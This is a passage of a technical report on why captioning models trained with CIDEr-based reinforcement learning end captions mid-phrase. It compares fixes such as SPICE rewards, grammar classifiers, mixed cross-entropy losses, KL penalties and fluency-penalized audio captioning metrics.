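A penalty discourages a fragment only if it is larger than the amount the fragment adds to the score. In Guo and colleagues' models, deleting a fragment lowered an affected caption's CIDEr by about 11 or 12 points, or 0.11 to 0.12 on the scale that training programs often use. A penalty of that size would cancel the average gain, but some fragments add far more, such as the one in the dog example, which raised the score by 0.53.

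The simplest penalty would subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever count_bad flags the last word. A model trained this way could switch to endings missing from count_bad's list, such as "and" or "her". Researchers would then need another way to measure fragments, since count_bad would be part of the training reward.

### Adding SPICE to the reward

Li and colleagues tested a reward that adds SPICE to CIDEr. SPICE breaks a caption into facts about objects, their attributes and their relations, and checks how many match the reference captions. Li and colleagues argue that SPICE penalizes an abnormal ending because it treats the ending as an unmatched object and relation.

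| Reward | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.2 | 20.3 |
| CIDEr | 120.9 | 21.0 |
| CIDEr + SPICE | 120.4 | 21.3 |

They take the higher SPICE and lower CIDEr as a sign of better grammar and content. But a model trained on SPICE should score higher on SPICE even if its grammar stays the same. The fall in CIDEr from adding SPICE is also small, at 0.5 points. Counting the end token, which removed the fragments in Hu and colleagues' experiment, lowered CIDEr by 2.0 points on average.

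Li and colleagues' model trained by reinforcement learning alone produced the caption "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a" even though its reward included SPICE.

Even if SPICE penalizes a fragment as Li and colleagues describe, the penalty is probably too small to offset the fragment's CIDEr gain. SPICE is an F-score, so if a caption contains six facts, three of which match, and the references contain 20, it scores 2 × 3 / (6 + 20), or 0.231. One more unmatched fact lowers the score to 2 × 3 / (7 + 20), or 0.222. That loss of about 0.009 is less than a tenth of what a fragment typically adds to CIDEr.

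A caption that ends in "with a" may receive no penalty, because the phrase does not name a second object and the program that extracts the facts may find nothing to count.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE also has a loophole, because it does not penalize a caption for stating the same fact twice. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on SPICE alone and got long captions full of repeated phrases. One ends with "on the street in front of a bus on", and another with "a man in a chair holding a".

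The four SPICE captions that Liu and colleagues print have endings that look like CIDEr fragments, but a length limit caused them. The program stopped the model at 30 symbols while it was still generating, and all four captions are exactly 30 words long.

Liu and colleagues fixed the repetition by adding CIDEr to the reward with equal weight, and they say that CIDEr ensures fluency. Li and colleagues added SPICE to CIDEr partly to improve grammar. Neither metric directly measures fluency or grammar.

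Human raters judged captions acceptable about 4 percentage points more often when the model was trained on the combined reward than when it was trained on a mixture of CIDEr and older overlap metrics. Liu and colleagues did not include a model trained on CIDEr alone in this test, so it does not show whether SPICE reduces fragments.

### Learning a grammar score from bad captions

A grammar score can also come from a model trained to recognize bad captions. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) needed one in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* because they had replaced CIDEr with a score from CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. Grammar has little effect on the CLIP score, and the captions soon degenerated. One ends with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

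Cho and colleagues made ungrammatical examples by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, replacing or shuffling words in human captions. They then trained a small network attached to CLIP's text encoder to estimate the probability that a caption is grammatical. The reward is twice the CLIP score plus this probability.

Removing words can produce a dangling ending, but it rarely does. The program picks one of the five operations, and to remove words it picks a length of one to three words and a random position. For "a brown dog running on a beach with a stick", it would have to remove either "stick" or "a stick". The chance is

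$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9}\right) \approx 1.4\%$$

The program can also remove "with a stick", which leaves a grammatical caption labeled as ungrammatical. This happens about 0.8% of the time. Hundreds of thousands of training captions would still include thousands of dangling endings, but these are a small part of what the network learns.

The grammar score raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. People also preferred the resulting captions to those of a CIDEr-trained model, by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. The raters compared the captions overall and on background, objects, attributes and relations, but not separately on grammar.

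Cho and colleagues never combined the grammar score with a CIDEr reward, so their results don't show whether it removes the fragments that CIDEr training can cause. The examples they print from their CIDEr-trained model are all complete, and that model may have had no fragments to remove. A direct test would add the grammar score to a CIDEr reward that leaves out the end token, then measure the bad-ending rate.

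*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) identifies captions that stop early, such as "a man playing with a cat in", as a fault of models trained on CLIP-based rewards. The other faults it lists are a repeated final word and a concept mentioned twice.

Self-Cap uses a captioner's own mistakes as bad examples. It first trains captioners on two CLIP-based scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S, and collects their flawed captions. It then fine-tunes CLIP to match each image with its human caption rather than the flawed ones, and uses the fine-tuned CLIP as the reward for a new captioner.

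These examples worked better than artificial ones. Self-Cap reached a CIDEr score of 81.4 with them. When Moratelli and colleagues instead trained the reward on human captions they had corrupted by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words, the score was 41.2. Adding the artificial examples to the real ones lowered the score from 81.4 to 60.4.

Moratelli and colleagues measure grammar by counting repeated n-grams. The table gives the average number of repeated single words per caption for models with the same image encoder.

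| Training | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 112.4 | 1.47 |
| CIDEr reward | 129.0 | 1.36 |
| CLIP-S reward | 1.1 | 11.17 |
| PAC-S reward | 40.7 | 5.08 |
| Self-Cap reward | 81.4 | 2.63 |

The CIDEr-trained model scores best on this measure, but repetition counts cannot detect a dangling ending. "A person holding a cell phone in a" has as many repeated words as "a person holding a cell phone in a room". Self-Cap clearly reduces repetition compared with the other CLIP-based rewards, but its effect on early stopping is unknown.

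The same approach could target CIDEr fragments more directly. A captioner trained on CIDEr without the end token would produce plenty of bad examples. Moratelli and colleagues did not try this.

Another option is to reward each word separately. *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning* (Li and Chen, 2020) trains a network to distinguish human captions from generated ones word by word. The vocabulary includes the end token, so stopping after "with a" could receive a low reward even if the rest of the caption is good. SCST cannot do this because it gives every token in a caption the same credit.

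Li and Chen also tested whether the word rewards can locate mistakes. They looked for a sharp drop in reward and had the model rewrite the caption from that word on. This scored 0.5 CIDEr points lower than rewriting from a random position for captions from a model trained with reinforcement learning, but 2.3 and 4.1 points higher for captions from two adversarially trained models. Li and Chen did not count dangling endings.

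A newer reward from Tang and colleagues measures "completeness", meaning the share of facts in the image that the caption covers, not whether its sentences are finished. Adding "with a" to a caption states no new fact, so this reward would remove CIDEr's incentive to add such fragments but would not penalize them.

### Fixing captions after training

A program can also prevent fragments while it generates captions from a trained model. Whenever the last word is on a list of bad endings, the program sets the end token's probability to zero, so the model has to continue.

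Suppose that after "with a" the model gives the end token a probability of 0.90, "stick" 0.04, "frisbee" 0.03 and all other words combined 0.03. Blocking the end token raises the other three probabilities to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and greedy decoding picks "stick". The caption is now complete, but the model originally gave "stick" a probability of only 0.04.

The caption also might not end after the noun. SCST could have made the model less likely to stop after a complete phrase, so it might add "in a" and then need another noun. If this repeats until the length cap, the caption can still end mid-phrase.

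The choice of word list matters more when blocking the end token than when counting fragments. Blocking it after all 17 words would prevent the model from ending a caption at "a living room with the television on" and force it to add something. Blocking it only after "a" avoids this problem and would cover about nine in ten of Hu and colleagues' fragments. The remaining fragments made up about 5% of all their captions.

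Deleting fragments afterward is safer because it adds no new claims about the image. It makes the caption readable but leaves out any other object that a completed ending could have mentioned, such as the shower in the bathroom photograph.

Neither blocking nor deletion changes the model's parameters, so the fragments will return when anyone uses the model without the extra step. Further training on the same reward will continue to encourage them. These repairs make the most sense for a model that is too expensive to retrain or whose training code is unavailable.

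Zheng and colleagues instead rewrite captions with a second model, a polishing network that reads the whole draft and the image, then generates a new caption. They train it to recover human captions from noisy versions produced by the original captioner. The network can therefore replace a wrong word in the middle of a sentence as well as repair its ending.

| Decoding method | Bad endings before | Bad endings after |
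|---|---|---|
| Top-g beam search | 38 | 5 |
| Diverse beam search | 45 | 5 |
| Random sampling | 166 | 41 |
| Top-p sampling | 114 | 19 |
| Top-s sampling | 110 | 11 |

The network removed between 75% and 90% of the bad endings. It also raised the average CIDEr of randomly sampled captions, with five per image, from 55.6 to 82.2. Greedy captions had fewer errors to correct, and their CIDEr rose only from 110.0 to 110.4.

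These results may not carry over to CIDEr-trained models. The endings that Zheng and colleagues corrected were mostly occasional sampling errors, whereas a model trained on CIDEr without the end token stops early in about half its captions. The polishing network would need to train on drafts that stop early in the same way. It would also have to keep learning from human captions, because the same CIDEr reward could teach it to produce fragments too.

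## Does mixing in cross-entropy loss help?

Keeping the cross-entropy loss during reinforcement learning should reduce dangling endings if its weight is high enough, because human captions almost never stop after "a". Direct evidence for this is scarce. One published mixture of cross-entropy and reinforcement learning still produced a fragment, and searches found no study that measures how the rate of bad endings changes with the weight.

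### The mixed objective

A mixed objective is a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{XE}}$$

The cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{XE}}$, uses a human-written text, and the reinforcement loss, $L_{\text{RL}}$, uses a text sampled from the model. When γ = 1, the mixed loss is ordinary SCST.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first combined SCST with cross-entropy in this way, to summarize news articles. They credit Wu and colleagues (2016) with a similar loss for machine translation. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with its reference. They set γ to 0.9984, so the cross-entropy loss had a weight of 0.0016.

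Their reward-only model often wrote short, truncated sentences near the end of a summary. Its summary of a Formula One race contains the sentence "Lewis Hamilton has." and ends with "In. . . And. ." That summary still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, a measure of single-word overlap, while the mixed model's more readable summary scored 44.0. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
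|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Mixing in cross-entropy loss restored readability but lost about 60% of the gain in ROUGE-L. On a second dataset, of *New York Times* articles, it lost only 6%.

### Which loss is stronger after "with a"?

Suppose a reference caption continues "with a stick". Cross-entropy training raises the logit for "stick" and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If the end token has probability *p*, the negative gradient on its logit is −*p*.

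The reward pushes the other way when a fragment raises the score. As in the earlier calculation, the average push is Δ*p*(1 − *p*), where Δ is the amount the fragment adds to the reward. In Guo and colleagues' models this was about 0.12 for a typical fragment. If *w* is the weight of the cross-entropy loss divided by the weight of the reward loss, the total push is proportional to

$$\Delta\,p(1-p) - w\,p$$

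With Δ = 0.12 and *w* = 0.1, when *p* is 0.10, the reward contributes +0.0108 and cross-entropy −0.0100, so stopping after "with a" becomes slightly more likely. When *p* is 0.30, the contributions are +0.0252 and −0.0300, so stopping becomes less likely. They balance at *p* = 1 − *w*/Δ, which is about 17% here. If *w* is at least as large as Δ, the total is negative at every probability and the fragments disappear.

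The table shows where the end token's probability after "with a" would settle, for a typical fragment and for the one in the dog example.

| Relative weight of cross-entropy, *w* | Fragment adds 0.12 | Fragment adds 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

This original calculation assumes that the sampled captions contain "with a" as often as the references do. If they contain it twice as often, which is plausible once the model has started adding fragments, the weight must be twice as high.

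The table predicts almost no effect at a cross-entropy weight of 0.0016, but Paulus and colleagues' readability score rose from 4.18 to 7.04 at that weight. A stray "In." may add so little to the ROUGE score of a 50-word summary that even a small cross-entropy penalty outweighs the gain. They also describe γ as correcting for a difference in size between the two losses, so the same weight can have different effects in different implementations. The best weight also depends on the reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that a better reward metric gave a better summarizer with a lower γ.

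### A mixed loss for video captions

*Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017) brought the mixed loss to captioning, with CIDEr as the reward. With γ set between 0.9985 and 0.9995, CIDEr on the MSR-VTT videos rose from 44.6 to 51.0.

Raters compared the mixed model's captions for 250 videos with those of a model trained on cross-entropy alone. They saw no difference in coherence in 92.8% of the pairs, preferred the cross-entropy caption in 4.0% and the mixed model's in 3.2%. If half of the mixed model's captions had stopped mid-phrase, raters would almost certainly have preferred the cross-entropy captions more often, so the mixed model probably produced few fragments.

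Mixing in cross-entropy loss may not be the reason. Pasunuru and Bansal did not test a model trained only on the reward, and they do not state whether the reward counted the end token. Phan and colleagues had seen fragments on the same dataset when the reward did not count the end token.

Unfinished captions did appear during training. One sample, "a panda is eating some fried", had a CIDEr score of 256.8, and Pasunuru and Bansal list it among captions that CIDEr overrates. They also tested a reward that subtracts a penalty when a classifier's score for whether the human caption implies the generated one is below 0.33. The panda caption scored 0.14. On MSR-VTT the penalty was 0.45, nearly four times what a typical COCO fragment adds to the reward. That is large enough to discourage most fragments if captions ending in "with a" also score below the cutoff, which they did not test.

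### Li and colleagues' plain sum

Li and colleagues compared four ways of training the same COCO captioner. The plain sum weighted the supervised loss by 0.1 and the reward loss by 1. The reward was CIDEr plus SPICE. The retrieval column shows how often the model ranked the right image first when given its own caption.

| Training | CIDEr | SPICE | Retrieval | End of the bathroom caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
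| Supervised only | 110.2 | 20.3 | 55.6% | "and a glass shower" |
| Reward only | 120.4 | 21.3 | 38.9% | "and a sink in a" |
| Plain sum | 119.3 | 21.2 | 42.6% | "and a sink and a" |
| Meta-learning | 121.0 | 21.7 | 56.9% | "and a sink and a shower" |

The plain sum lowered CIDEr by 1.1 points without fixing the bathroom caption. In the four other examples Li and colleagues print, the reward-only and plain-sum captions are all complete. They chose the images as illustrations and give no bad-ending rate for any of the models, so the plain sum could have made fragments less common without eliminating them.

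It is also a weaker test of mixing than it looks, because the supervised loss is not ordinary cross-entropy. It is contrastive, which means that it trains the model to tell a matching caption from a mismatched one. For a caption *S* and an image *I*, Li and colleagues compare the model's probability *p* with the probability $p_b$ from a frozen model that they trained with cross-entropy:

$$G(S,I) = \sigma\big(\log p(S \mid I) - \log p_b(S \mid I)\big)$$

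The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is $-\log G$ for the image's own caption plus $-\log(1-G)$ for a caption of a different image.

When the two models agree, *G* is 0.5 for both captions, and training raises the probability of the matching caption as strongly as it lowers that of the mismatched one. People wrote both captions, and both have a noun after "with a". The effects on this shared pattern cancel on average, so at first the loss doesn't discourage captions from ending at "with a".

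The contrastive loss offers some resistance to fragments once they spread, because human captions then become less probable than under the frozen model. In the simplified calculation, its push on the end token equals the cross-entropy push multiplied by *p*/(2 − *p*), which is close to zero while fragments are rare. With a weight of 0.1 and a typical fragment, the end token's probability would settle at about 62%, compared with 17% for ordinary cross-entropy. This could explain why the plain sum still produced "and a".

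Li and colleagues do not say how the reward treats the end token. Their reward-only model produced fragments, so the reward probably left the token out. The scorer probably dropped the full stops in their captions too, because counting them would have had much the same effect as counting an end token.

### The meta-learning update

Li and colleagues argue that adding the two losses moves the parameters in a direction between the two gradients, which may be best for neither. Their alternative adapts a method called model-agnostic meta-learning. Each update has four steps:

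1. Starting from the current parameters θ, take a trial step that lowers the supervised loss, giving θ₁′.
2. Starting from θ again, sample captions and take a trial step that lowers the reward loss, giving θ₂′.
3. Compute the gradient of the supervised loss at θ₁′ and, with newly sampled captions, the gradient of the reward loss at θ₂′.
4. Discard both trial versions and use the two gradients to update θ itself.

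The final step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\big(0.1\,\nabla L_1(\theta_1') + \nabla L_2(\theta_2')\big)$$

where β is the step size, $L_1$ is the supervised loss and $L_2$ is the reward loss. The plain sum uses the same weights but computes both gradients at θ. Meta-learning therefore needs four gradients per update instead of two. Its aim is to find parameters from which a single step in either direction works well.

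This model had the best CIDEr score, although its 0.6-point lead over reward alone is no larger than the differences between random seeds in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Its 1.7-point lead over the plain sum is harder to attribute to chance. Retrieval improved much more, from 42.6% to 56.9%.

The meta-learning update does not specifically target endings. While stopping after "with a" is still rare, a trial step on the reward makes it more likely, which strengthens the next reward push toward it. A trial step on human captions makes it less likely, which weakens the next supervised push against it. By this reasoning, meta-learning should restrain new fragments slightly less than the plain sum does.

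Better image recognition more plausibly explains the word "shower". The model's SPICE score for relations between objects was 7.4, compared with 5.6 for the plain sum. As in the dog example, naming the right object adds more to the CIDEr score than stopping early does.

### Experiments that varied the weight

Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, come closest to the missing experiment. They trained two COCO captioners on cross-entropy plus a CIDEr reward and varied the reward's weight from 0 to 20 to balance accuracy (measured by CIDEr) against diversity (how much ten captions of the same image differ).

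A higher reward weight made the captions more accurate but more alike. For a photograph of a woman playing a video game, raising the weight from 5 to 20 increased the average CIDEr score from 94 to 148 and lowered diversity from 0.81 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Chan considered 5 a good balance.

If the cross-entropy loss had a weight of 1, reward weights of 5, 10 and 20 correspond to *w* = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For a typical fragment, the simplified calculation predicts that the end token's probability after "with a" settles at 0%, 17% and 58%, respectively. The experiment therefore covers the range where the weight should matter most, but Wang and Chan do not mention unfinished endings or how the reward treats the end token.

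Their printed examples are too few to settle the question. For two other images, all 20 captions from a model trained on CIDEr are complete, but the captions for each image are nearly identical, so they amount to little more than two examples. Even if half of all images led to fragments, both sets would be complete about a quarter of the time.

Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, repeated the experiment and found a simpler way to trade diversity for accuracy. They left a cross-entropy model unchanged and lowered its sampling temperature, which makes probable words even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If ten nouns share most of the probability equally, an end token with a 1% chance drops to about 0.1%. Lowering the temperature should therefore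 also reduce accidental early stops, without using a CIDEr reward that can train the model to stop early.

Luo and Shakhnarovich released their code as part of self-critical.pytorch, whose evaluation script includes count_bad, but they did not report bad-ending rates in their paper. Guo and colleagues measured those rates but did not vary a mixing weight. Researchers still need to train one captioner at several cross-entropy weights, with the end token left out of the reward, and report the bad-ending rate, caption length and CIDEr for each weight.

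Wang and colleagues' aerial-image captioner already mixes the two losses and leaves the end token out of the reward, but they do not report the weight or the number of fragments. As another safeguard, they sample only from the three most probable tokens during reinforcement learning. After cross-entropy training, the end token is unlikely to be among them after "with a". If it isn't, the model never samples the early stop, so the reward cannot reinforce it.

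### Penalizing drift from the pretrained model

Another way to keep a captioner close to normal English is to penalize it for departing from the model that cross-entropy training produced. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities become more different. The training objective becomes the reward minus β times this divergence.

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni et al., 2024) gives the optimal solution to this objective, which multiplies each caption's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If a fragment adds 0.12 to the reward, its odds relative to the finished caption are therefore multiplied by exp(0.12/β). A fragment that started with a 1% chance would end at 1.8% with β = 0.2, 10% with β = 0.05, and 80% with β = 0.02.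 The penalty never removes the fragment completely, but in the simplified calculation cross-entropy can if its weight is high enough.

Cross-entropy acts on human-written captions, which rarely include an opening such as "a tall building with a clock tower with a", whereas a KL penalty acts on captions the model samples, so it applies directly to such openings. But the penalty also preserves the pretrained model's mistakes, which cross-entropy keeps correcting.

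Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) compared both methods on a captioner in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. The reward came from a game in which a listener uses the caption to pick the correct one of two cartoon scenes. They measured fluency as the caption's log-probability under a separate language model, so values closer to zero indicate more fluent captions.

| Training | Fluency | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
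|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward only, after captioning | −442.0 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward with KL penalty | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Mixed, cross-entropy weight 0.1 | −18.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Mixed, cross-entropy weight 1 | −10.7 | 90% | 69% |

Both methods prevented the collapse seen in the reward-only model, which produced captions such as "it is camping camping" with the last word repeated many times. At similar fluency, the mixed loss kept much more of the gain with the trained listener, though people did no better with its captions. With a cross-entropy weight of 0.1, captions still had visible errors, such as "mike is jenny on the the tent". The game does not reward matching n-grams, so these results concern general fluency and do not show how either method handles CIDEr fragments.

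Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues built the KL penalty into a method called DiCO, which trains the captioner to prefer the best of five beam-search captions. With a reward based on CLIP, a grammar classifier accepted 95.4% of DiCO's captions and only 2.6% of those from SCST. With CIDEr as the reward, DiCO scored between 143.5 and 144.2, compared with 143.3 for SCST, but the grammar results cover only the CLIP-based rewards. The penalty is not the only difference between DiCO and SCST, since DiCO's training can favor a fragment only if it is among the five beam-search captions.

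A KL penalty needs no reference captions, so it is practical for large vision-language models trained on images without them. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) applies one at every token because, without the penalty, a reward for avoiding invented objects can turn captions into bare lists of objects.

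## Do other tasks and metrics produce the same fragments?

Other tasks and metrics produce the same fragments. Models that describe sounds end captions mid-phrase after CIDEr training, and a storytelling model trained on METEOR ended sentences with "of the". The cause is therefore not specific to COCO or CIDEr, although the metric affects how much the rest of the text degrades.

Audio captioning means describing a sound recording in a sentence. Researchers adopted its metrics and SCST from image captioning. The survey *Automated Audio Captioning* (2022) cites a finding that reinforcement learning can add repeated words and incorrect syntax.

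### A metric that penalizes unfinished sentences

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, show the effect of adding three useless words, "and in the", to the caption "wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking". The human reference is "paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background".

| Metric | Original caption | With "and in the" |
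|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| CIDEr | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| SPICE | 0.44 | 0.44 |

For BLEU-1, three of the original caption's eight words match, which gives 0.375, and a penalty for being one word shorter than the reference lowers this to 0.33. The longer caption has five matches in 11 words and no length penalty, so it scores 0.45. The fragment gains from both matching and length, as it did in the dog example. The SPICE score does not change, which is evidence against relying on SPICE to penalize bad endings.

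Zhou and colleagues' alternative, FENSE, combines a similarity score with a fluency penalty. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the caption's list with each reference's list and averages the results to get the similarity score. A second model, the error detector, estimates the probability that the caption has a fluency error. If that probability is above 0.9, the program divides the score by 10.

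The researchers trained the detector on human captions that they had damaged automatically. It has five error classes: incomplete sentence, repeated event, repeated adverb, missing conjunction and missing verb. To make incomplete sentences, the researchers added endings seen in real output, such as "and a". They tested the detector on 723 hand-labeled machine captions. Of the captions it flagged, 96.8% had an error, but it missed about a quarter of the faulty captions.

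Zhou and colleagues also asked people to choose the better of two captions for the same clip. When models had written both captions, CIDEr matched their choices 61.2% of the time on AudioCaps, compared with 73.6% for Sentence-BERT alone and 84.6% for FENSE. On Clotho, adding the detector to Sentence-BERT raised agreement from 66.9% to 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues told people to consider fluency, which favors a metric with a fluency penalty, but the gain also suggests that errors were common enough to affect many choices.

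On Clotho, both people and FENSE ranked a system trained by reinforcement learning last of four. A system of this type had recently come second in a competition scored with CIDEr and SPICE. The top-ranked system reused a human caption from the most similar training clip instead of writing a new one.

### Higher CIDEr without closer meaning

*Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) measured captions before and after reinforcement learning, and also ran them through a correction model that deletes unwanted words.

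The last column below is this report's own estimate. If flagged captions are about as similar to the references as unflagged ones, and the detector flags a share *f* of all captions, FENSE equals the similarity score multiplied by (1 − 0.9*f*).

| Dataset | Captions | CIDEr | FENSE | Similarity without the penalty | Flagged, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 2% |
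| | after | 84.1 | 21.8 | 62.9 | 73% |
| | after, then corrected | 82.2 | 45.8 | 63.0 | 30% |
| Clotho | before reinforcement learning | 42.1 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 11% |
| | after | 48.7 | 20.7 | 49.1 | 64% |
| | after, then corrected | 45.9 | 30.8 | 49.2 | 42% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr by 10.7 points on AudioCaps and 6.6 on Clotho, but similarity in meaning stayed level or fell slightly. The other metrics did not improve on AudioCaps either, with BLEU-4 falling from 28.2 to 27.5 and SPICE from 18.6 to 16.3. The paper does not name the reward, but these results suggest that it was CIDEr. SCST on COCO, by contrast, had raised several metrics outside its reward.

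The estimated 73% covers more than bad endings, because the detector also flags complete sentences such as "a dog is barking and a dog is barking". Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were unfinished endings, so their results are not directly comparable with the rates near 50% on COCO.

### Deleting repetitions and "extra tails"

Zhang and colleagues' correction model uses only the caption, not the audio, to label each word as "keep" or "delete". It is a small network that processes the caption in both directions, so it can use the words before and after each one.

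The model's training data includes five damaged versions of each human caption. Four repeat a verb, an adverb, part of the sentence and the whole sentence, respectively. The fifth adds an "extra tail", as in "the audience laughed and applauded and a". The program that adds the words also records which ones the model should delete. The data includes undamaged captions too, so that the model learns to leave correct text alone.

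This approach can catch fragments that a list of final words would miss. One of their examples, "a door is being opened and closed and then", ends in "then", which is not on count_bad's list.

The model was 99.9% accurate on artificial errors but did much worse on real ones. By the estimate above, it reduced the share of flagged captions from 73% to 30% on AudioCaps and from 64% to 42% on Clotho. Real errors probably vary more than the five artificial types. The model also cannot add a missing verb or conjunction, because it can only delete words.

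Correcting the captions lowered CIDEr by 1.9 points on AudioCaps and 2.8 on Clotho, or 18% and 42% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Many errors remained, so removing all of them might have lowered CIDEr further. Similarity in meaning barely changed, which suggests that the deleted words added little information.

SPICE rose by 1.5 points on AudioCaps after correction and stayed the same on Clotho. It therefore seems to penalize some of these errors, though not reliably.

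### How the DCASE challenge changed its ranking

DCASE is an annual competition for systems that analyze sound. Its captioning task had used SPIDEr, the average of CIDEr and SPICE. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023) announced a ranking by SPIDEr-FL, which applies the fluency penalty from FENSE to each caption's SPIDEr score.

The new metric changed which entry won. The table shows DCASE's results for the winning entry, the organizers' baseline and all four entries from the runner-up, a team at Hanyang University. Scores are multiplied by 100.

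| Entry | Reinforcement learning | SPIDEr | SPIDEr-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | no | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Hanyang 4 | yes | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| Hanyang 1 | no | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| Baseline | no | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| Hanyang 3 | yes | 33.5 | 23.1 |
| Hanyang 2 | yes | 33.0 | 22.9 |

Hanyang's three entries with reinforcement learning had the three highest SPIDEr scores of all 29 submissions, but two of them fell below the baseline under SPIDEr-FL.

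*Improving Automated Audio Captioning Fluency Through Data Augmentation and Ensemble Selection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports that SCST with CIDEr as the reward raised one model's SPIDEr score from 29.1 to 32.0 but cut its SPIDEr-FL score from 29.0 to 15.4. Training with a learning rate 50 times smaller improved both scores, to 33.0 and 22.7. The model with the highest SPIDEr score produced the caption "a fishing line is being wound up and a keys in".

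Kim and colleagues addressed the problem with an ensemble of four models trained without reinforcement learning and one trained with it. The ensemble scored 34.1 on SPIDEr and 33.2 on SPIDEr-FL, compared with 30.8 and 30.5 for the four models alone. For the same recording, it produced the caption "a fishing reel is being wound up and a bell is ringing".

Hu and colleagues' ensemble of four models still ended half its COCO captions in fragments, but all four had learned to stop early. Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of five models. If one gives the end token a 90% chance after "a" and the other four give it almost none, the average is only about 18%, so another word can be more likely. Kim and colleagues appear to have chosen the models by their scores on the same test clips, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

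### Do newer systems still need a fluency penalty?

DCASE (2024) switched the competition's ranking to FENSE, and the detector flagged errors in 0% to 1.2% of the captions from each of the 31 systems. The published rates can also be used to check the estimates above. For the system with the highest error rate, the formula gives 1.4%, close to the reported 1.2%.

At such low rates, the penalty lowered no system's SPIDEr score by more than about half a point on the scale above. The change in metric had a larger effect on what kind of caption could win. In DCASE's results, the first-placed system had the lowest CIDEr-D score of all 31 systems, at 34.4, compared with 44.2 for the baseline.

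Teams ranked by FENSE have a strong reason not to submit a model whose captions often stop mid-phrase, so these results do not show that CIDEr training no longer caused this problem.

Researchers still report the penalized metrics, and fluency errors can still affect comparisons between recent systems. In *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (2026), the new model outscores one based on the BEATs audio encoder by 1.8 points on SPIDEr and by 3.0 on SPIDEr-FL, the penalized version. The penalty must have lowered the BEATs model's score by at least 1.2 points, which implies that the detector flagged roughly 4% or more of its captions.

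Audio captioning research still uses reinforcement learning. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) uses SCST with a reward model trained to predict which captions people prefer. This removes the direct incentive to match n-grams, but the paper warns that models can exploit such rewards by producing very long captions or repeating words.

Replacing n-gram overlap with a score from an audio-text model does not guarantee fluency. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (*CAF-Score*, 2026) note that metrics based on CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, often miss syntactic errors. CLIP rewards caused similar problems in image captioning. A separate fluency check is useful whenever the training reward does not measure grammar.

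The competition itself no longer provides a yearly check, because none of the seven tasks listed by DCASE (2026) is audio captioning.

### Would counting the end token help in audio?

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues state whether their reward counts the end token, so their results cannot show whether the remedy works for audio or whether omitting the token caused the fragments.

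Nothing in the CIDEr formula suggests that it would affect unfinished endings differently in audio captions than in image captions. "And a + end" should be as rare in human captions of sounds as in captions of photographs. Counting the end token would not penalize repetition such as "A dog is barking and a dog is barking", because that caption ends normally.

A useful experiment would train the same audio captioner with and without the end-of-sequence token in the reward. If the explanation from COCO is right, including the token should eliminate almost all incomplete sentences but leave many repeated events. The experiment would report the detector's error classes separately, because a single fluency score could hide this difference.

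The implementation also has to reward the right tokens. Rennie and colleagues recommend applying the reward up to and including the first end token in a sampled caption. If that token gets no reward, the model doesn't learn to end its captions, and its sentences run on. Rewarding later words makes no sense because generation would already have stopped.

### Storytelling with METEOR as the reward

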